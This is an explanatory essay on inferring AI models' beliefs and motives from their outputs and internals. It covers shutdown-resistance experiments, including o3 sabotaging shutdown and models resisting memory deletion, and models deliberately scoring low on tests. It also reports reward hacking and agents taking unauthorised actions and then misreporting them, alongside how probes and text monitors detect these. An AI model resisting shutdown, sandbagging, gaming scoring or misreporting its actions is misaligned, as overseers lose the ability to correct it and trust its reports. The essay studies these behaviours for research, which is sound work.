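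A network may arrive at the belief state without updating it token by token. *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations* (Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues, 2025) analyses a one-layer transformer trained on Mess3. Its attention starts from the average belief and adds a correction for each earlier token that doesn't depend on the other tokens. In one network, the correction was multiplied by 0.55 for each further step back. The resulting points form a different fractal from the belief states, which appear only after the perceptron block.

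The proof that a good next-token predictor must hold all the information relevant to the future applies to recurrent networks, which pass a fixed-size state from one token to the next. Shai and colleagues hypothesise that the same is true of transformers, with the information spread across layers. In *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025) point out that next-token training doesn't guarantee that a transformer's final-layer vector fully summarises the past, because the model can look up earlier tokens when predicting later ones. They add a second training objective, in which a small network must predict the next final-layer vector from the current one and the next token. If training meets both objectives perfectly, the final-layer vector must contain all the information from the past that is relevant to the future.

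Correct predictions don't show how a model encodes the information either. Shai and colleagues cite a transformer with hand-chosen weights that perfectly predicts the process that has 36 belief states. It doesn't encode those states linearly, so a linear probe could miss them. Likewise, a network that reports whether a count is odd or even might store the full count, such as 7, and extract "odd" only at the last step. It would then draw more distinctions than the task requires, but give the same answers as a machine that stores a single bit.

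## What can be inferred from outputs alone

Outputs can show that one number is enough to predict many different answers, though they don't always reveal how a model encodes a quantity. We make similar inferences about people. If a neighbour says that it will probably rain, takes an umbrella and moves a picnic indoors, we infer that she believes rain is likely and predict that she will turn down a bet that the afternoon will be dry. Smolin and Wilder tested whether such predictions work for language models.

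### One number behind sixteen answers

Each of their cases contains an unknown fact, such as whether a patient has chronic kidney disease. They put several questions about the case to a model and assume that a single number z, between 0 and 1, lies behind all the answers. They interpret z as the model's degree of belief that the fact is true. Given z, the answers are independent, so z screens them off from one another: once we know z, the answer to one question doesn't help us predict the answer to another. For a yes-or-no decision, the rule is

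logit Pr(a = 1 | z) = α + β · logit(z)

Here a = 1 means the model takes the action, for example recommending a test, and logit(p) = ln(p/(1 − p)) is the natural logarithm of the odds for a probability p. The researchers fit α and β to each question and require β to be positive. The model is equally likely to act or not when logit(z) = −α/β, and a larger β makes the probability of acting rise more steeply around that point. If β is 2 and that point is z = 0.2, the formula gives a 16% chance of recommending the test at z = 0.1 and a 94% chance at z = 0.5.

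If β must be positive, z cannot serve as a code, like the number whose binary digits encoded sixteen answers. Under the formula, the chance of acting can only rise as z goes from 0 to 1, whereas the third binary digit of z changes seven times over that range. The restriction comes from decision theory. A person who wants to test only patients who have the disease should become more willing to test as the disease becomes more probable.

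The scale of z also has to be chosen, because replacing z with its square and adjusting the linking functions to match would leave every prediction the same. Smolin and Wilder set the scale by asking the model to state a probability and requiring the average stated probability at each value of z to equal z.

The study used three domains with 500 cases each: patients from a US health survey, transcripts of the game Werewolf, in which players try to work out who is secretly a werewolf, and social-science experiments whose results the model had to forecast. Each case came with 16 questions. Three asked how likely a fact was, as a number, on a five-point scale and as a choice of five ranges. One asked for a plain decision. The other twelve were four sets of three equivalent decisions. In one set, the first question told the model to test a patient if the probability of disease was at least 20%.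 The second asked whether to test if missing a case was four times as bad as an unnecessary test. The third offered a bet that won four points if the patient was ill and lost one otherwise. To get the best average result, the model should start choosing the test or the bet when the probability of disease reaches 20%.

For each of nine models, the researchers fitted the formula on some cases and tested it on others. In the test cases, they inferred z from the three likelihood answers and used it to predict the 13 decisions, then did the reverse. They scored the predictions by concordance, the share of pairs of cases that the predictions put in the right order. Guessing would score 0.5. The predictions scored about 0.8 to 0.95 for strong models, with an R² of 60–90%, and much lower for weak models.

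The predictions also carried over to new kinds of question. Smolin and Wilder fitted a shared formula to two of the three wordings and tested it on the third, or fitted it in two domains and tested it in the third. For the most capable models, concordance stayed close to 1 on these yes-or-no decisions, and R² was roughly 0.6 to 0.8. Accuracy fell much more for weaker models, which often required a higher probability to accept a bet than to make the equivalent decision when it was worded differently. For the most capable models, the stated probability alone gave over 90% of the predictive performance of all the other answers combined.

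### Would any accurate forecaster look the same?

We would largely expect one number to fit more capable models' answers better even if each answer came from a separate calculation. Suppose sixteen doctors who have never met each answer a different one of the questions about every patient. If they all judge the risk of kidney disease well, one number per patient will predict their answers, because each answer follows the patient's real risk. The doctors have no shared mental state that the number could describe.

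The fit measures whether the model's answers agree with one another, not whether they are accurate. A model that overestimated the risk to smokers in all sixteen answers could fit as well as one that judged it correctly each time.

Smolin and Wilder also tried replacing z with a pair of numbers and, separately, allowing more flexible curves between z and the answers. Neither change detectably improved the predictions. This is limited evidence for a single belief, because all sixteen questions concern the same unknown fact and so leave little for a second number to explain. A harder test would include questions that also ask how serious a missed diagnosis would be for this patient.

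Another of their experiments does distinguish a model from the sixteen doctors. They had two models, Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2, reason about each case in writing without stating a probability. They sampled five pieces of reasoning for each of 30 cases and asked for a probability five times after each piece, which gave 750 answers per model in each domain. About half of the variation among answers to the same case depended on which reasoning came before. In a further test with all 16 questions, answers that followed the same reasoning generally predicted one another better than answers that followed different reasoning.

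Doctors who made independent errors would not show this pattern, because the patient is the same throughout. So z can vary while the case stays fixed, and the answers must share some further cause. But in this experiment that cause is the written reasoning, which an observer can read. We can't tell from the experiment whether any activations correspond to z, so on this evidence z is still only an intervening variable that summarises the answers.

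### Is predictive success all that belief requires?

Interpretationists hold that such a summary can be enough. On their view, a system has beliefs and desires if and only if the hypothesis that it has them, and acts rationally on them, explains its behaviour well. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) quotes the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who wrote in 1981 that anything whose behaviour we can predict well in this way "is in the fullest sense of the word a believer". On this view, attributing z to a model does not depend on finding it among the activations.

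*Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (2024) gives a rough standard for explaining behaviour well: the hypothesis must be sufficiently simpler than the alternatives, and it must predict accurately across a wide enough range of circumstances, including ones that haven't occurred. The transfer to new wordings and domains is evidence of this kind of prediction, but it covers only single decisions about yes-or-no facts. Smolin and Wilder accept that a sceptic could agree with all their results and still deny that the models have beliefs.

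The sceptic may be using a different definition. *Language Models as Agent Models* (2022) defines a belief as a component of an agent's state that carries a lot of information about its past observations. By that definition, two systems with identical outputs could have different beliefs, or one could have beliefs and the other none. The disagreement doesn't affect forecasts of a system's answers, because z predicts them equally well on either view. It does matter to an engineer who wants to change a belief by editing activations, because z may not correspond to anything that can be edited.

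Interpretationism also implies that an attribution fails if it stops predicting behaviour when circumstances change. A dispute that began in 2025 shows how researchers can test for this.

### Did models that resisted shutdown want to survive?

*Shutdown resistance in reasoning models* (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, 2025) describes experiments at Palisade Research, a US group, in which models worked on a series of simple maths problems and, partway through, saw a notice that the computer would shut down. OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 runs. When the researchers added a warning that the model would "never run again", every model they tested resisted substantially more often. They suggested a preference for survival as one possible explanation, but cautioned that the warning was unrealistic and that the models probably recognised it as fiction. In October 2025,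 TRT World's *Advanced AI models show "survival-like" behaviours, researchers warn* reported that AI models may be developing a "survival drive".

If models resist shutdown during maths tests because they want to survive, they should also resist when they have no work left to finish, and resist harder when the shutdown is permanent. Another possible explanation is that the models were told both to finish the problems and to allow the shutdown, and couldn't tell which instruction took priority. In that case, resistance should disappear when the instructions make the priority clear or no longer conflict.

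Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2025), in Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, tested these predictions on Gemini 2.5 Pro. In their version, the model runs a command to get each problem and must submit all its answers at the end. On the third use, a message says that the next use will shut the machine down. They counted a run as compliant only if the model's next action was to run the command, and they did 1,000 runs under each condition:

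| Condition | Compliant runs |
|---|---|
| No advance instruction about shutdown | 7% |
| Advance instruction to allow shutdown | 84% |
| Instruction that shutdown takes precedence over everything else | 100% |
| The same, with notice that a newer model will replace this one, which will be wiped | 100% |
| Original instructions, but shutdown comes after the answers are in | 100% |

This strict measure counts a run as a failure if the model tries to submit its answers early or save its results. The model often did one of these, so the 7% doesn't mean that it sabotaged the other 93% of runs. With the clarified instructions, o3 and o4-mini didn't try to avoid shutdown either, with or without the threat of replacement.

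The last two rows are the strongest evidence against a survival drive, because such a drive should have been easiest to see there. The rise from 84% to 100% is harder to interpret, since the new instructions also told the model to keep running the command. In some earlier runs it had stopped acting, apparently as a way of complying. Even 1,000 compliant runs out of 1,000 are compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 0.3%. Rajamanoharan and Nanda conclude only that this set-up provides little evidence of self-preservation, and they do not rule out a mild preference that clear instructions override.

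A commenter on the Palisade report proposed a more specific cause. Developers train reasoning models on tasks with automatically checkable answers, and the commenter suspected that the models were acting as if a hidden grader would score the maths. The commenter rewrote the instructions so that, after a shutdown notice, only shutting down earned points. o3 and o4-mini then never avoided shutdown in 100 runs each, and codex-mini avoided it once. With an added line much like "you will never run again", every model still avoided shutdown in 2% of runs or fewer.

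### Palisade's reply

Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade had already tried clearer instructions, because commenters had blamed their first results on conflicting instructions. The clearer instructions reduced resistance to shutdown but did not eliminate it. Codex-mini still prevented shutdown in 47% of runs when told to allow it "even if you have not completed the task". Rajamanoharan and Nanda tested Palisade's wordings in their environment and found them less effective than their own.

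Palisade later published a larger study of thirteen models, which Thorstad (2026) assesses in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*. The three most capable models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, resisted shutdown in 88–95% of runs. An instruction to comply reduced this to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4 still resisted in 2% of runs when told that shutdown took priority over "literally any other instruction". Thorstad points out that the remaining resistance comes largely from one of the thirteen models, on one kind of task.

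The two groups disagree less than the headlines suggest. Palisade's researchers replied that they had never claimed that models have a general survival motive, and that they too attribute the resistance largely to a drive to complete the task. A commenter on Rajamanoharan and Nanda's post found this worrying enough, because a model that resists shutdown to finish its work has already worked out that staying on is useful, and the same reasoning applies to almost any goal. One of the post's authors answered that a goal a user sets and can override in a prompt is much less dangerous than one a model carries from task to task.

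"Self-preservation" can refer to how much a model values staying on for the current task, or how much it values staying on regardless of the task. Compliance after the maths was finished is evidence against the second but not against the first.

### Later tests of the same attribution

Unclear instructions also explained a related behaviour, deliberately failing a test. In *How to design environments for understanding model motives* (2026), models read a document saying that scoring above 50% in arithmetic would prevent their deployment. DeepSeek R1 scored 50% or less in 60.5% of runs, and o3 in 31.6%. In its written reasoning, R1 often quoted a sentence saying that the testers wanted to find out whether it could be deployed, and concluded that they wanted a low score. After the researchers removed that sentence and made the policy less prominent, the rates fell to 4.2% for R1 and 0% for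 o3.

Other studies have varied the threat and the obstacles to the task separately. *Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) gave ten models office-like tasks with a tempting shortcut, such as disabling the controls that would shut a machine down. The models took the shortcut in 5.1% of 1,680 runs. Blocking the legitimate way to finish the task raised the rate by 15.7 percentage points, while describing the stakes as existential had no comparable effect. These results fit a drive to complete tasks much better than a desire to survive.

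Models may also fail to comply with a shutdown request because they doubt who sent it. In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) inserted shutdown requests into recordings of agents at work and let the models check a digital signature. Across three sets of tasks, the models failed to comply in 0.8%, 1.4% and 3.6% of cases. Without the signature check, the rates on command-line tasks rose from 11.7% to 47.5% for Qwen 3.8 27B and from 0% to 23.0% for Anthropic's Fable 5. But doubt can't be the whole explanation, because some models verified a request and still carried on, saying they had work to finish.

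Some results that appear to favour a survival motive could also come from models arguing for whichever side they are assigned. Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*, asked 23 models whether to replace a working system with a slightly better one. Each model judged the same figures twice, once as the existing system and once as the replacement. Most models favoured their assigned system both times in over 40% of scenarios. A model that simply argued for its assigned side would do this in every scenario, and a replacement that isn't yet in use has no existence to preserve.

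*SurvAIval* (2026), by Zhang, Li and colleagues, provides better evidence. The researchers tested 15 models in conversations where a simulated person left the model to decide something about its own future. In 26.4% of 6,944 episodes, the model tried to prevent or delay the outcome the person needed. The researchers then changed one condition at a time. When the model faced restrictions instead of permanent deletion, the share of episodes in which it cited its own fate fell from 10% to 3%, while the share in which it cited the task stayed at 12%. When the work could go on without the model, the share in which it cited the task fell to about 6%, and the share in which it cited its own fate didn't change.

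In another comparison, models deliberately gave wrong answers on a knowledge test in 24% of episodes when a high score meant deletion, and in 5% when it had no consequences. Concern for the task can't easily explain this difference, but a misreading might. Models could also take the sentence announcing the deletion as a hint that somebody wants a low score, as R1 did. Other comparisons had nothing to do with the model's survival. A coding agent asked to delete its own memory resisted in 10% of episodes, and in 54% when the memory held the only copy of a clinic's notes.

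The general difficulty, according to *Why did my model do that?* (2026), is knowing what a change to a prompt really changes. *Model Incrimination* (2026) therefore relies on agreement between independent experiments. A change with no effect can also mislead. In one scenario from *Why did my model do that?*, Kimi K2.5 edited a company's funding email and, in 65% of runs, revealed that the main client was using the company's product for mass surveillance in Myanmar. Moving the client to Sweden did not affect this rate at first, but lowered it once the researchers had removed several other reasons to object. Similarly, the threat of being wiped and replaced might have had no effect on Gemini because clear instructions outweighed any preference it had.

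## Whether reading the inside improves the forecast

Smolin and Wilder's single number accounted for 60–90% of the variation in strong models' answers, and they inferred it without looking at activations. A reading from inside a model helps a forecaster only if it accounts for some of the variation that is left. Added predictive value measures how much it helps:

added predictive value = held-out score with text and reading − held-out score with text alone

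"Text" stands for everything the forecaster can see without opening the model, such as the prompt, the written reasoning and the output so far.

Researchers often use a simpler method. They score a probe and a text classifier separately, then subtract one score from the other. This can badly mislead. The forecaster who reads doses in grams correctly but gets all 12 questions about tablets wrong scores 94% on the 200 painkiller questions. Suppose a reading of the model's activations is right on those 12 questions and no better than a coin toss on the other 188. Alone, the reading would score about 53%, 41 percentage points below the text-only forecaster. But a forecaster with both can use the reading when a question counts tablets and the dose everywhere else, and so get all 200 right. The reading's added predictive value is therefore 6 percentage points.

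Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, therefore compared a probe trained on a baseline with one trained on the baseline and the activations together. They were studying how much a model's layers reveal about a word's part of speech, and their baseline was the vector that the model looks up for the word before it takes in any context. In ELMo, an older language model, subtracting the result for the baseline alone from the result for the activations alone gave 0.20 bits of information for the first layer after the lookup and 0.16 for the second. When both probes had the baseline, the figures were 0.22 and 0.20, so half of the apparent loss between the layers was information that the word itself already supplied.

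Weak predictors can improve a forecast for the same reason. In *detecting high stakes interactions with activation probes*, researchers averaged a probe's forecasts with those of a small text model on the cases where the probe was least certain. This improved the forecasts, even though the text model was the weaker of the two. OpenAI's *investigating task specific prompts and sparse autoencoders* reports that probing a model and also asking it directly worked better than either method alone.

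### Information and computation

Once we have a model's weights and its full input, its activations add no information about its output, because we could compute them ourselves. This is an instance of the data processing inequality, which states that no computation on data can increase the information they contain about something else. If reading the activations improves a forecast made from the full input, it must supply the result of a computation that the forecaster couldn't do or hadn't learned to do.

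Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, illustrate this with intercepted messages in code. In standard information theory, the coded messages reveal as much about the enemy's plans as the decoded ones do, since someone with unlimited computing power could decode them. Anyone else would much rather have the decoded version. Xu and colleagues therefore measure information relative to a family V of predictors that the forecaster is able to use, such as all linear classifiers. The remaining uncertainty about an outcome Y, given evidence X, is the smallest average penalty that any predictor f in the family can achieve:

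H_V(Y | X) = minimum over f in V of the average of −log₂ f(Y given X)

The penalty is 0 when the predictor gives the true outcome a probability of 1, and 1 bit when it gives it a probability of one half. The usable information in X is the amount by which X lowers this uncertainty. Hewitt and colleagues extended the definition to a reading R for a forecaster who already has the text T:

usable information in R beyond T = H_V(Y | T) − H_V(Y | T, R)

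This is added predictive value with the penalty as the score. Suppose a model answers "yes" if exactly one of two random input bits is 1. A logistic regression on the two bits can only add up weighted inputs, so it does no better than giving each answer a probability of one half, which leaves 1 bit of uncertainty. If some activation is 1 when the bits differ and 0 otherwise, a regression that also receives this activation can predict every answer, so the reading is worth 1 bit. If the forecaster can also multiply the inputs, it can compute x₁ + x₂ − 2x₁x₂, which equals 1 exactly when the bits differ. The activation's value then falls to zero, although the model hasn't changed. If V contains every possible function, no reading adds predictive value beyond the full input. This restates, in bits, the argument that no internal quantity is needed.

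Reading a model's activations can also save computation. The model has to compute them anyway, and as *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) explains, a monitor that reuses them doesn't need a second language model to process the whole text. In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues found that linear probes detected attempts to get round a model's safeguards about as well as a separate classifier 2% of the model's size, with almost no extra computation. A forecaster with enough computing power to run the separate classifier would not need the probe for its accuracy.

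The argument from the data processing inequality fails when part of the input is missing. A company may hide the model's written reasoning or the instructions it puts before the user's message. Activations can then carry information that no amount of computation could extract from the visible text. Missing reasoning matters even if the whole prompt is visible, because a program picks the reasoning's tokens partly at random, so the prompt doesn't determine them. *Why2Speak* (2026) compared probes with a word-frequency classifier trained on the input text. Before the model reasoned, the probes beat the classifier only modestly, but afterwards they beat it by much more. By then the activations reflected reasoning that the classifier had never received, so the larger gap doesn't show how the probes would compare with someone who could read it.

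A reading of an internal quantity can also make up for not having the model's weights. For example, knowing P helps a forecaster who has seen the painkiller model answer only ten questions.

### Activations and text on the same cases

Reward hacking is exploiting a flaw in how a task is scored instead of doing the task, for example by copying a leaked answer. Goodfire, a company that develops tools for looking inside models, found reward hacking in 50–96% of runs by three open models on three benchmarks (*Models know when they're reward hacking*, 2026). The researchers used simple made-up examples of code to compute a direction in the models' internal activations, and found that it accompanies reward hacking. They report that their probes catch hacks missed by language models that read the written reasoning.

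If probes add predictive value, we would expect them to catch some hacks that a text monitor misses, but catching them isn't enough to establish that value. Suppose a text monitor catches 80 of 100 hacks, and a probe catches 10 of the other 20. If the probe also raises more false alarms, the text monitor might have caught the same 10 with a lower threshold. Accuracy doesn't help either when nearly every run contains a hack, because a monitor that flags every run would be right nearly every time. Most studies therefore report the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, however common the behaviour is.

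Fayyazi, Kamal and Pedram (2026), in *The Agent Knew*, made a much more detailed comparison. They gave four open-weight models simulated office and computing tasks. Each task had two versions that differed in a single fact, such as a line of policy, which permitted a critical action in one version and forbade it in the other. The researchers tried to forecast whether the model would take an unauthorised action and, if it did, whether its final report would misrepresent what it had done.

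The researchers compared three forecasters. The first was a linear reading of activations. The second was a classifier trained on the frequencies of words in everything the model had seen and written up to that moment. The third was a language model that judged the history and the written reasoning without any training on the task. They fixed all three before testing them on new scenarios. They calculated the AUROC within each combination of model and task, so that a forecaster could not score higher just by recognising which tasks tend to go wrong.

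| Forecast | Activations | Text classifier | Judge | Activations minus text classifier (95% interval) | Cases (positive) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised action, just after the model learns the decisive fact | 0.580 | 0.546 | 0.551 | +0.034 (0.006 to 0.060) | 9,287 (3,085) |
| Unauthorised action, just before the model acts | 0.941 | 0.934 | 0.944 | +0.007 (−0.006 to 0.021) | 43,210 (3,079) |
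| The same, compared only with authorised uses of the same action | 0.916 | 0.945 | 0.949 | −0.028 (−0.036 to −0.020) | 21,012 (3,079) |
| False report | 0.715 | 0.786 | 0.656 | −0.071 (−0.144 to −0.001) | 1,155 (210) |
| False report, when told to keep permissions out of the reasoning | 0.809 | 0.777 | 0.652 | +0.031 (−0.063 to 0.134) | 574 (75) |

Forecasts from activations were slightly better than those from text right after the model read the decisive fact, when no method forecast well. Once the model had written out its plan, the text classifier did about as well as activations, and it was better at telling an unauthorised action from the same action with permission and at forecasting false reports.

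These rows compare activations with text. For false reports, Fayyazi and colleagues also tested the two together, which measures how much predictive value activations add to text. The combined predictor's AUROC was 0.04 lower than the text classifier's. In theory, usable information can't be negative, because a forecaster can ignore a useless reading. But a predictor fitted to a limited number of episodes may give the reading too much weight and then do worse on new ones.

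When the models were told to keep permissions out of their reasoning, activations beat the judge by 0.157 (interval 0.007 to 0.283). (The judge scored only about a third of the cases, so paired differences don't equal the differences between the table's columns.) The activations' advantage is the study's best evidence that they help when written reasoning is uninformative. But the word-frequency classifier also beat the judge under those instructions, and the difference between the classifier and the activations could easily be due to chance. The judge's poor score is therefore weak evidence that the text lacked the information.

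A later version combined several readings of activations and used no text. On 434 episodes from three models with no instruction to hide anything, it scored 0.847 against 0.814 for the text classifier, but the interval for the difference, −0.046 to 0.130, included zero. The text classifier scored higher on two of the three models, Google's Gemma-4 and OpenAI's gpt-oss, so the overall lead came from Qwen3.8. On 521 episodes with the instruction to hide, the combined readings scored 0.884 against 0.791, and the interval, 0.016 to 0.202, excluded zero. Only 32 of those episodes contained a false report, and the researchers had not registered the comparison in advance.

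Other studies report larger gains over weaker baselines. *Doomed from the Start* (2026) used probes to predict which agent runs would fail and stop them. On a shopping task, a probe on a small Qwen model saved 41.6%, against 9.9% for a scorer that used only easy-to-compute features of the agent's behaviour. Adding these features to the probe didn't improve it, so for this forecast they added nothing useful to the activations. A language model that read the whole run would have been a stronger baseline. Ivanova, Tyagi and colleagues compared six methods on seven tasks that involve analysing written reasoning, and no method was best on all of them.

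### Asking the model again

A forecaster who can't see inside a model may still be able to question it. In *Predicting the Performance of Black-box Language Models with Follow-up Queries*, Sam, Finzi and Kolter (2025) had a model answer a question, then asked it roughly 50 yes-or-no questions, such as "Do you think your answer is correct?" They recorded the probability of "yes" for each and trained a linear classifier on these probabilities to predict whether the original answer was right.

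For the largest Llama 3 model tested, the follow-up questions had an AUROC of 0.95 on Natural Questions, a set of open-ended factual questions, while a probe scored 0.71. On SQuAD, which tests reading comprehension, the scores were 0.89 and 0.71. The probe did better at predicting whether the same model would correctly classify a text as hateful or not. Its predictions were perfect, while the follow-up questions scored 0.79.

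The probe in these tests read activations only at the last token, so a better probe might have done better. The follow-up questions also used more computation. Each of the 50 questions runs the network again with its earlier answer in view, which gives the forecaster results that the original activations needn't contain. Follow-up questions also work on closed models, where they can't be compared with probes, but their results there were less impressive. On Natural Questions they scored about 0.68 for both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini, slightly below a method that samples several answers and measures how much their meanings vary.

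Probes did better in a test from November 2026. *Confidence Without Cause* (2026) compared ways to predict, for 135 families of physics problems, whether a model's answers were sensitive to misleading shortcuts. A check that puts two queries to the model scored 0.668, a classifier that reads the written reasoning scored 0.599, and a language-model judge scored 0.480, no better than guessing. A combined predictor without activations scored 0.705. Adding activations raised this to 0.772, a gain of 0.067 with an interval from −0.001 to 0.137.

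However, a simple predictor based on entropy, a measure of how spread out the model's output probabilities are, scored 0.727 by itself. That is higher than the baseline, a combined predictor that was supposed to represent everything outside the model. Compared with the entropy predictor, the gain falls to 0.045. With only 135 families, the data are compatible with no gain or with one large enough to matter.

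### Controls for a claimed gain

A fair test therefore needs the strongest text predictor one could reasonably build, and a model's stated confidence is usually a poor substitute. *Pinocchio* (2026) trained a small separate model to read questions and answers and predict which answers were wrong. On 1,953 held-out examples it scored 0.88, while the answering models' stated confidence scored 0.65. A probe that scored 0.80 would look impressive if compared only with stated confidence, even though the text predictor did better.

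Sometimes the strongest text predictor is trivial. *Linear probes add little for verifiable reward hacking* describes a small Qwen model trained on arithmetic with a deliberate bug in the scoring program. The model learned to copy a wrong number from the prompt, and a probe detected this with an AUROC of 0.998. But a program that checked whether the answer matched the number in the prompt was right every time, and the size of the answer alone gave an AUROC of 0.98. At the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything, the probe scored 0.565, so it was useful only once the cheating was already visible. The experiment used one small model and a toy task, and the author tried and failed to produce a subtler form of cheating, for which the probe might have improved detection.

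Probes may also pick up words that give the behaviour away. *Linear probes rely on textual evidence* tested probes for deliberate underperformance, flattery and bias. When the researchers filtered out tokens that revealed the behaviour, such as those in instructions or reasoning, the AUROC fell by 8 to 38 points. In *Internal-State Probes Read the Situation, Not the Action*, Fomin, David and LeVi similarly conclude from three negative results that a probe that appears to forecast a harmful action may only be detecting the situation in the prompt. Fayyazi and colleagues' paired tasks guard against this, because both versions have the same situation and action and differ only in whether the action is permitted.

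Probes can also be tested on new data. Sam and colleagues trained a probe to predict errors on SQuAD and applied it to Natural Questions, where it scored 0.49, no better than chance. The follow-up questions scored 0.90 on the same transfer. *Cross dataset transfer evaluation of deception probes* tested models with 1 to 9 billion parameters and suggested that what a deception probe learns may depend largely on its training set. Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, moved probes between models by describing each activation by its angles to the activations of a fixed set of examples. A probe for the correct answers to science questions scored 99.4% on its own model and 99.2% on others, but one for TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, fell from 89.1% to 72.5%. They found that this transfer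 can fail even when a probe trained on the new model reads the same property well. A probe's failure on new data is therefore evidence against the probe, but not necessarily against the hypothesised quantity.

A flexible probe can also learn the task itself, with little help from the model. Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed the control task as a remedy in 2019, and Dimofte, Bau and colleagues (2026) point to it in *Model Internals Speak Volumes*. The researcher gives every word an arbitrary label, say 1 for "cat" and 0 for "river", and trains the same kind of probe to predict the labels. Because the labels are arbitrary, the probe can succeed only by memorising them. If it does nearly as well on this as on the real task, its success on the real task is little evidence about the model. A related check is to shuffle the labels, as Shai and colleagues did with belief states. In the arithmetic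 experiment, shuffling gave 0.54, close to chance. *Represented but misread* (2026) combined shuffled labels with four text baselines: fragments of words; whole words and word pairs; 14 surface statistics, such as sentence length; and the average of the vectors that the model looks up before any processing.

### Networks that have learned nothing

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and found parts of its brain whose activity appeared to predict the emotions in the pictures. They had tested many locations without correcting for the number of tests. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) makes the same point about neural networks, using copies with random weights. These copies have learned nothing, so if a probe works as well on them as on the trained model, its success can't be due to anything the trained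 model learned.

The first experiment used BERT, an older language model, and 1,000 sentences from film reviews. The researchers trained probes on BERT and on 100 copies with random weights to tell positive reviews from negative ones. To calculate a p-value, they counted the copies that did at least as well as the trained model, added one, and divided by 101. Probes on every layer of the trained model easily beat random guessing, but at no layer were the results statistically distinguishable from those of the random copies.

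Random layers scramble information without destroying all of it. The vector for "dreadful" still differs from the vector for "delightful" after passing through them, and a probe can learn to use the difference. For parts of speech, only BERT's middle layers beat the random copies. In a third experiment, probes estimated the latitude and longitude of places from a small model's activations as it processed their names. The model's initial token vectors, before any further computation, already gave an R² of about 0.45. Random layers reduced this to 0.38, while the trained model's final layers did clearly better than the random ones. Training therefore improved the estimates, but by much less than a comparison with guessing would have suggested.

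Sentiment and geography are properties of the text, but the same control is useful for forecasts of behaviour. If activations from a random network improve a text classifier's forecast as much as the real model's activations do, the gain comes from a richer description of the text and isn't evidence about what the model computes. Even if the real activations help more, that doesn't show that they are needed, because training may create information in them that a forecaster could get from the output alone, as in the arithmetic experiment.

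### What a gain or a null result shows about need

When a reading of a model's internals adds nothing to a forecast, the researcher may have looked in the wrong place or used too simple a probe. Dimofte and colleagues had two models navigate grids and trained probes on their reasoning to predict the next of four possible moves, where guessing would be right 25% of the time. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, a linear probe was right 80.0% of the time at tokens that their method selected and 65.5% at random tokens. For a Qwen model, the figures were 50.3% and 34.7%. A small neural network reached 86.0% on the selected tokens for GPT-OSS-20B. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) points out that activations can contain a lot of information about something in a form that a simple predictor can hardly use.

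An internal quantity can affect a model's behaviour even if measuring it perfectly doesn't improve the forecast. P, for example, influences the warnings, but knowing its value doesn't help a forecaster who can read the dose.

If an internal reading improves the forecast, this shows that the reading is needed relative to the predictors the researchers tried. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026), which compares activations with text embeddings as predictors of how a story will continue, notes that an advantage over particular text predictors doesn't show that the text lacks the information. The improvement also doesn't show whether changing the quantity would change the behaviour. Testing that requires an intervention.

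Whether a better forecast means that activations are needed depends on the accuracy the forecaster requires. Suppose a forecaster wants to predict unauthorised actions with an AUROC of at least 0.9. Just after Fayyazi and colleagues' models read the decisive fact, activations have a statistically significant lead over text, but their AUROC of 0.580 is far too low. Just before the action, activations and text both pass 0.9, so activations aren't needed. The strongest case for needing them is in predicting false reports by models told to keep permissions out of their reasoning. If the forecaster requires 0.85, the combined readings reach it, at 0.884, but the word-frequency classifier doesn't, at 0.791. However, that comparison didn't include a language model trained on text from the same kind of episodes. If such a model also reached 0.85, the forecaster wouldn't need activations there either.

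## Whether changing the quantity changes the behaviour

A quantity can predict a model's behaviour perfectly without helping to produce it, as P does in the version of the painkiller model whose last stage doesn't use P. To test whether a quantity affects behaviour, researchers change it while the model runs and compare the outputs. How they change it affects what they can conclude.

### Steering, ablation and patching

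Suppose an activation vector is h = (3, 4) and the direction of interest is v = (1, 0), which has length 1. The reading is h·v = 3 × 1 + 4 × 0 = 3. Steering with a strength of λ = 2 gives

h + λv = (3, 4) + 2 × (1, 0) = (5, 4)

and raises the reading to 5. Ablation gives

h − (h·v)v = (3, 4) − 3 × (1, 0) = (0, 4)

and lowers it to 0. Neither operation touches the second number, because v has no component there. The ablation formula works only if v has length 1. With (2, 0) in its place, h·v would be 6, and the formula would subtract 12 from the first number instead of 3.

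Steering adds a fixed amount to the reading, so it tests the effect of increasing the quantity. Ablation sets the reading to zero, which tests what happens without the quantity if zero means that it is absent. But if the reading averages 2.5 on ordinary inputs, zero may be an abnormal value. Researchers can then set the reading to 2.5 on every input, which removes the differences between inputs but keeps the usual level.

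Patching takes the new value from another run. If the activation in that run is (7, 1), patching the whole vector gives (7, 1), and patching only along v gives (7, 4). The result depends on which run supplies the value. In the painkiller model, copying P from a run on a 6-gram dose into a run on a 2-gram dose makes a warning appear, so P is sufficient for the warning. But P is not necessary, because the warning remains when P is copied from the 2-gram run into the 6-gram run, where Q alone still triggers it.

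If the last stage warned only when P and Q both output 1, the results would reverse. Copying a 1 into the 2-gram run would do nothing, and copying a 0 into the 6-gram run would remove the warning. P would be necessary for the warning but not sufficient. A researcher who patches in only one direction will therefore miss P's role in one of these two models.

### Pearl's three levels

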